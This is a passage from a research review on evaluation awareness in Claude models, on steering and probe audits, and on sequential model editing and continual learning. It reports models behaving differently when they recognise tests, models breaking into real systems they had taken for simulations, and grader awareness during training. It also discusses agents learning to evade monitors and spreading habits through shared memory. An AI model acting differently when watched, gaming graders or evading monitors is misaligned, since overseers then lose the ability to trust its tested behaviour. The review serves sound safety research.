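For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a stricter measure based on one description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), taken just before each reply. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of replies in the automated audits, no signs in 83.0%, and unclear signs in the rest. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of these results, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unspoken awareness, 0.8% with only spoken awareness and 0.3% with both. Of the individual conversations in the audits, 71.3% contained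 no unspoken awareness.

The NLA detected awareness of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 replies (roughly 0.3%) from real coding work inside Anthropic. This suggests that the NLA rarely gives false positives on ordinary work, though it may give more in unusual, high-stakes situations. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with the NLA.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activations largely separate tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

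Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, compares three measures of recognition: probes, NLA descriptions and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three gave high readings in the automated audits, but they agreed only weakly about which conversations the model had recognised as tests. Scenarios built from real coding sessions looked about as natural as real use by the probe measure, but still looked much more like tests by the other two. Anthropic concludes that there may be several kinds of evaluation awareness, or that some of the measures are poor.

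During training in some coding environments, NLA descriptions showed that an earlier version of Mythos 5 also represented the grader that would score its work, usually without mentioning the grader. Suppressing this representation reduced habits such as stating that it had followed the instructions, but also lowered its reward. Anthropic could not find this grader awareness with SAEs.

### What the controls can rule out

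The table compares the suppression experiments across models. For Opus 4.6 and later models, the control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

| Model | Effect of suppressing recognition | Effect of control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 8–9% misaligned on honeypots | None misaligned |
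| Opus 4.5 | Modest rise in audits | Similar but weaker |
| Opus 4.6 | Moderate rise with one of four vectors | Much smaller |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Moderate rise with all three vectors | Smaller or not significant |
| Mythos 5 | Clearest rise with one of three vectors | Comparable or smaller |

In two of the five models, control vectors had effects of a similar kind or size, so part of the rise may come from steering itself. The rows are not directly comparable because Anthropic changed the tests, the vectors and the steering strength. For Mythos 5, it used a tenth of the strength it used for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

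Comparisons with random vectors can't show whether a recognition vector also changes something else that affects behaviour. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic warns that the testing-versus-conversation vector may also control how friendly and conversational the model is, as Aranguri and Bloom had found. That vector was the only one that clearly raised misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. A friendlier model might be more willing to help whether or not it thought it was being tested. A more informative control would change friendliness without mentioning tests.

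A model with known behaviour could provide a stronger check. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes models deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations. Researchers know in advance how such a model behaves outside tests, so they can see whether suppressing its recognition of tests brings out that behaviour.

The results for Opus 4.6 also have a more favourable explanation. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would be equally suspicious of real attempts. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the same directions on real misuse attempts. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, also recommends deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

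### Measuring without recognition, or training it away

In all these experiments, Anthropic weakens the model's recognition during a test to measure how the model then behaves, and the released model keeps its normal activations. A developer could instead penalise the same features during training, so that the released model would no longer recognise tests.

There is a reasonable argument for suppressing this recognition in the released model. If the model could not distinguish tests from real use, it would have to behave the same way in both. That would make every behavioural test more valid, including those run by outsiders who can only send prompts. Testers would also be examining the released model instead of a steered copy.

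Mistaking real use for a test can also cause harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests presented to them as simulations, after discounting evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk for Claude Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low".

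A developer would struggle to find out whether the training had worked. If it lowers the measured activation of a recognition feature almost to zero, the model may have lost the ability to recognise tests, or it may now represent them along another direction, as models in earlier experiments did with deception.

| After training against the feature | Recognition gone | Recognition moved |
|---|---|---|
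| Reading of the old feature in tests | Low | Low |
| Effect of suppressing the old feature | None | None |
| Misbehaviour in tests | Same as in real use | Possibly lower than in real use |

The second row shows that the developer would also lose the ability to use suppression as a measurement. When Sonnet 4.5 still refused to commit financial crimes with its recognition suppressed, the result was somewhat reassuring because subtracting the same directions changed its behaviour on other tests. After training against those directions, subtracting them might change nothing because they no longer carried information about whether the model recognised a test. An auditor could mistake this for evidence that the model behaves well without recognising tests.

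A new probe or NLA might find recognition that had moved elsewhere in the model, but results from such tools can differ a lot even when nobody has trained against them, as they did for Mythos 5. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often while becoming slightly better at identifying them. So neither less talk about tests nor a lower reading on one feature is good evidence that a model has stopped recognizing them.

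Permanently training away this recognition could also make the released model less safe, because suppressing it mainly increased cooperation with misuse. The features also have other uses, since a model presumably needs some representation of fake or suspicious content to warn a user about a scam.

Measuring a model's behaviour while suppressing its recognition of tests also has weaknesses, because steering leaves some recognition in place and may change behaviour for other reasons. But researchers can repeat a poor measurement with better steering vectors, whereas a training penalty would change the model that every later audit examines.

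Another approach is to make tests more realistic, which Anthropic called urgent after testing Sonnet 4.5. In Mythos 5, recognition was lowest in scenarios built from real coding sessions. But some scenarios are suspicious however well testers build them, such as a user asking a shopping assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Recognition in such a test does little harm if the model would be just as suspicious in a real case. Anthropic cannot check whether it would, because it has no reliable source of real conversations with comparable stakes.

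### What developers say about training on internal signals

Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and other concerns on every transcript during most of Mythos 5's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Another Claude model sorted the conversations with the highest scores, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way but "never used probe scores as a direct training signal". It did not change training in direct response to its concerns about grader awareness.

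The statement covers only how Anthropic trained one model, not how it will train later ones. The word "direct" limits it further, because fixing the problems that a probe finds still puts indirect pressure on the model, as Mowshowitz warned. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every answer, and Anthropic could still trust the probes more afterwards than if it had trained against them.

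Anthropic reports that it did not reward or penalize the content of Opus 4.5's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It tried to do the same with Opus 4.6, but a technical error let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. OpenAI's recommendation against strong training pressure on the chain of thought also concerns what a model writes, not its activations.

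## Repeated edits and models that keep learning

Most of the experiments so far change a model once and then test it. But developers have to keep changing a released model, because facts go out of date and users report new faults. Each change starts from a model that earlier changes have altered, so a method that works once may fail on the thousandth use, and the tools that guided the first change may stop working.

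### Thousands of facts, one after another

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite feed-forward weights. They never edited the same subject twice, so no edit contradicted another. As the edits accumulated, they tested the models on the new facts, the earlier edited facts and four ordinary language tasks.

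The damage came in two phases. At first, ROME installed nearly every new fact, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the facts, a single edit erased almost all the earlier ones, made the model fail the language tasks and prevented new facts from being installed. MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits in GPT-J, and the model lost roughly a third as many facts as with ROME.

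Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's sudden failures to edits of particular facts. One of these edits broke the model even when it was the first edit made, and it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. The edit did install its fact, so a developer who checked only the new answer would have recorded a success. With MEMIT, the edit that broke the model late in the sequence did not break it when made first, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

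### Keeping edits away from other facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by limiting how an edit can change a matrix. As in ROME, the matrix W turns a key, which identifies a subject, into a value. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve. A change Δ leaves all of these facts alone if

ΔK₀ = 0

Changes of this kind lie in what the paper calls the null space of K₀. To find it, Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the directions along which the keys vary. They keep the directions that the keys hardly use, with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, as the columns of a matrix Û. The projection P = ÛÛᵀ then removes the rest of any proposed change, so that

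(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The full update for a batch of new facts is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R the gaps between wanted and current values, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The identity matrix I keeps the change small. MEMIT's formula only discourages changes to other facts, while AlphaEdit rules them out for the keys in K₀, apart from the small eigenvalues it ignores.

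In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME changed the identity matrix so that the key (1, 1) returned (1, 3.5), but the key (1, 0) then returned (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). If all the keys to preserve lie along the first coordinate, the projection allows changes only along the second. If the edit fits the new value exactly, the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3.5). The key (1, 1) then returns (1, 3.5), and (1, 0) still returns (1, 0). If the preserved keys used both coordinates, however, the projection would block every edit.

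After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, scores on six general language tests held steady up to 3,000 edits, while the older methods' scores fell towards zero by 2,000. But the model kept the right answer for fewer similar subjects, down from 89% to 68%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers the sampled keys, so an edit can still affect a subject outside the sample if their keys overlap.

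### Beyond the original test

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these editing scores and continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of edits made so far for which each model preferred the new answer.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
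| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The test compares only two answers, so a score near 50% is no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space by the 5,000th. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, and it is hard to see how later edits could have repaired the earlier ones.

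The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound unsafe, its score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. A developer updating facts could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

Even at 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text while scoring well on the comparison of two answers. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which are designed differently from the original models. In Gemma 2, for example, an extra step rescales the output of the feed-forward block, so a change to the weights may not have the effect the formula relies on.

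Some newer methods last much longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several of them share one step. For each new fact, these methods compute a gradient v that shows how the layer's output should change. They then subtract the running average m of all gradients so far and divide by the running standard deviation s:

ṽ = (v − m) / s

Suppose two unrelated facts have the gradients (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and the running average is (5, 0, 0). The raw gradients point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96, and thousands of similar updates would add up to a large change in the model. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Early edits can help later ones by making the estimate of the average more accurate.

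Ma and colleagues built on this step with StableEdit, which makes a few practice edits first and corrects for correlations between coordinates. After 20,000 edits, Mistral-7B scored 87% on one set of new facts with StableEdit and zero with AlphaEdit. Llama-3-8B scored 86% on the same set with AlphaEdit but only 6% on another; with StableEdit it scored 91% and 98%. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, also reports that competing methods often lost early edits or produced broken output in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

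After 500,000 edits, StableEdit still scored between 71% and 75% on the new facts in three models. The edits also raised Mistral's score on unrelated facts from 42% to 56%, although this measure is meant to check that behaviour on those facts stays the same. StableEdit's general tests, which went up to 30,000 edits, covered language tasks such as judging grammar and sentiment, so they would not have revealed the kind of damage to refusals that Suresh and Hariharan found.

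### Checking and redoing failed edits

Another option is to store the edits separately from the original weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPAIR*, copy a feed-forward matrix several times and write the edits into the copies, which they call side memories. For each input, the system measures how much each copy would change the block's output:

score = ‖a(W′ − W)‖

Here a is the block's internal activation, W is the original matrix and W′ is an edited copy. The system uses the edited copy with the highest score, or the original matrix if no score passes a threshold.

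REPAIR also collects the questions on which edits fail, deletes the side memory with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed examples. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer 68% of the time, or 65% when the question was reworded, and 89% of unrelated answers were unchanged. The overall score, the geometric mean of these three rates, was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for MEMIT and 0.01 for ROME.

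These results stop at 1,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit's decline. The monitoring also checks only whether the edits produce the intended answers, so it would not detect a loss of refusals. Once REPAIR has trained on the failed questions, they can no longer serve as a held-out test. In a separate test, accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after only 100 edits.

### Updating preferences in sequence

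Developers also need to update behaviour, for example when a general assistant starts to give medical or legal advice. Training on the new preferences can weaken the old ones. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six preference datasets in turn, covering areas including instruction-following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Their method, also called LifeAlign, changes both the training loss and how it applies each update to the weights.

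The loss starts from DPO. If r measures how far the model already favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and σ again converts r into a number between 0 and 1, LifeAlign uses

loss = −(1 − σ(r))² log σ(r)

The DPO loss has only the logarithm, without LifeAlign's extra factor. That factor is 0.78 when r = −2, so a pair the model gets wrong keeps most of its influence. It is 0.014 when r = 2, so training almost ignores a pair the model has already learned. LifeAlign also mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks.

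After each task, LifeAlign simplifies the weight update by keeping its strongest components. It then splits the result into a part u that lies in the space of earlier updates and a part n at right angles to it, and adds

n + 0.5u

to the weights. If an earlier update pointed along (1, 0) and the new one is (4, 3), the model receives (2, 3). AlphaEdit also uses a projection to limit interference, but it protects directions that the inputs use, while LifeAlign protects directions in which earlier training moved the weights.

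Li and colleagues measured forgetting with backward transfer, which is a task's score at the end of the sequence minus its score just after the model learned it, averaged over all tasks except the last. The scores combine two measures, word overlap with reference answers and grades from a language model.

| Training method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another | −13.4 | 22.3 |
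| The same, with stored examples | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| All six tasks together | – | 38.0 |

LifeAlign's average score over six tasks came close to that of training on everything at once, but an average can hide a loss on one task, such as harmlessness. The scores also come only from written answers, so they do not show whether a probe or SAE fitted before the first update would still work after the last.

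### Drift that task scores miss

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, looked for changes that task scores do not reveal. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to give

W′ = W + cBA

where c is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

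Paula and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on three tasks in succession: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. They repeated this for three models with about a billion parameters each. After every stage, they tested all three tasks and also ran the model on a fixed reference set that they never used for training. On this set, they compared the new model's next-token probabilities p with the original model's probabilities p₀:

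drift = Σ p log(p / p₀)

A KL penalty limits this quantity. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the updated model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models pick the same answer, so accuracy stays the same, but the drift is 0.23.

The arithmetic task consistently caused the largest increase in drift, and the Gemma model was the most sensitive. Paula and colleagues report cases in which task scores alone did not reveal harmful adaptation. Drift here means changed predictions, which may be harmless. The models trained on bare answers, such as a letter or a number, so some of the drift may reflect a new answer format. A developer can use the measure to see that something has changed and that another audit is due, but not to identify the change.

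### How an audit ages

An SAE or probe is trained on activations from one version of a model. Later training can move a concept to another direction or add new concepts, and the tool will still produce readings after these changes. An audit therefore describes only the version tested, and its findings need to be rechecked after each update.

SAEs trained on a base model, which only predicts text, work surprisingly well on the chat model built from it. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, compared SAEs trained on a base model with SAEs trained on its chat version. When the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations, the base SAEs harmed its predictions only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. Before using base SAEs to unlearn biology in a chat model, Farrell and colleagues found that the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by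 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) found much the same in Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words. The base SAEs worked about as well as new ones at every tested layer except the deepest. *Gemma Scope* offers the possible explanation that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and adds a few new ones that matter less for predicting text.

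Other kinds of change can do more damage, as *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found by pruning Gemma models, which means deleting some of their weights. Before pruning, the official SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Deleting half of the weights with a method that takes the activations into account raised this share to 2.4%. Simply deleting the smallest weights raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Although pruning differs from fine-tuning, the result suggests that how quickly an SAE becomes less accurate depends on the kind of update as well as its size.

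Good reconstruction is also a weak test of whether an audit still holds. Suppose an update adds a component for an unwanted trait that is orthogonal to everything the SAE represents and a tenth as long as the activation. If the SAE misses it, the unexplained share of the activation's squared length rises by only about 1 percentage point. A feature can also contribute to the reconstruction as before while the model starts to use it for something else, which would make its old label wrong.

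Probes can become unreliable faster, as general deception probes did during ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task. Replacing a failed probe requires labelled examples, which the developer may lack for a trait that appears only after an update.

### Learning after the final correction

Developers usually finish safety training and testing before release, and the weights then stay fixed until the next version. A continual learner would keep changing while people use it, by updating its weights or by storing memories that it consults later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn this way, argues that safety measures would then lose their "last-mover advantage", since they would no longer be the last thing to shape the model.

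Learning during use could change the agent's aims, because the developer no longer selects the training examples. The essay compares such an agent to a person whose pay depends on billable hours and who gradually becomes less honest about them. An agent might also revise its goals when they conflict and pass the conclusion on to other copies through a shared memory.

Tests before release would become less informative too, because testers would struggle to imitate the long chain of connected memories that an agent builds up over months of work. Testing the agent again at regular intervals is possible but expensive. Removing dangerous material from the training data would also be less effective, since the agent could come across it at work, or an attacker could supply it one piece at a time. Unlearning has the same weakness, as the relearning tests showed.

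An agent that can see a monitor's scores and learns from them is in effect training to get past that monitor, even if the developer never includes the scores in a reward. Developers could reduce this pressure by hiding the scores from the agent and discarding anything it learns from outputs that the monitor rejects.

How serious these risks are depends on how the model learns. The essay's main concern is weight updates that nobody can read and that can move the model arbitrarily far from the tested version. According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents that learn this way to the public, though competition from open models could change this. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that open-ended learning, such as inventing new fields, would require changes to the weights.

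Memories stored as text could make some inspections easier. A monitor could read what the agent has kept from its experience, compare it with the agent's reasoning and actions, and delete dangerous entries. A filter could check only what the agent kept rather than everything it saw. When an agent misbehaves in a new situation, the developer might be able to correct it without waiting for the next version.

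Readable memory has its own weaknesses. Text files are easy to copy, so an agent could spread its learned habits without access to its weights. A note may also leave out what drives the agent's behaviour, just as written reasoning can. Rewarding agents for harmless-looking notes could hide bad behaviour, as OpenAI's penalty on suspicious reasoning did.

### Auditing the same model again and again

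None of the studies described here follows a deployed model through repeated rounds of audit, edit and re-audit. Suresh and Hariharan came closest on the behavioural side by testing abilities and refusals after every 1,000 edits, but their edits installed facts from a benchmark rather than correcting faults found in an audit. The SAE comparisons cover only a single step of fine-tuning or pruning.

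Small risks could add up over a series of updates. If each update independently had a 5% chance of breaking a detector without anyone noticing, the chance that the detector still worked after 20 updates would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Faults that audits miss can also accumulate over repeated updates. Suppose each update introduces ten faults, and the audit finds eight but can never detect the other two. If developers repair all eight each time, the model will have 20 hidden faults after ten updates, even though every audit found the same number of faults and every repair passed its check. A study could measure this accumulation by planting known faults at each update and keeping some of them secret from the auditors.
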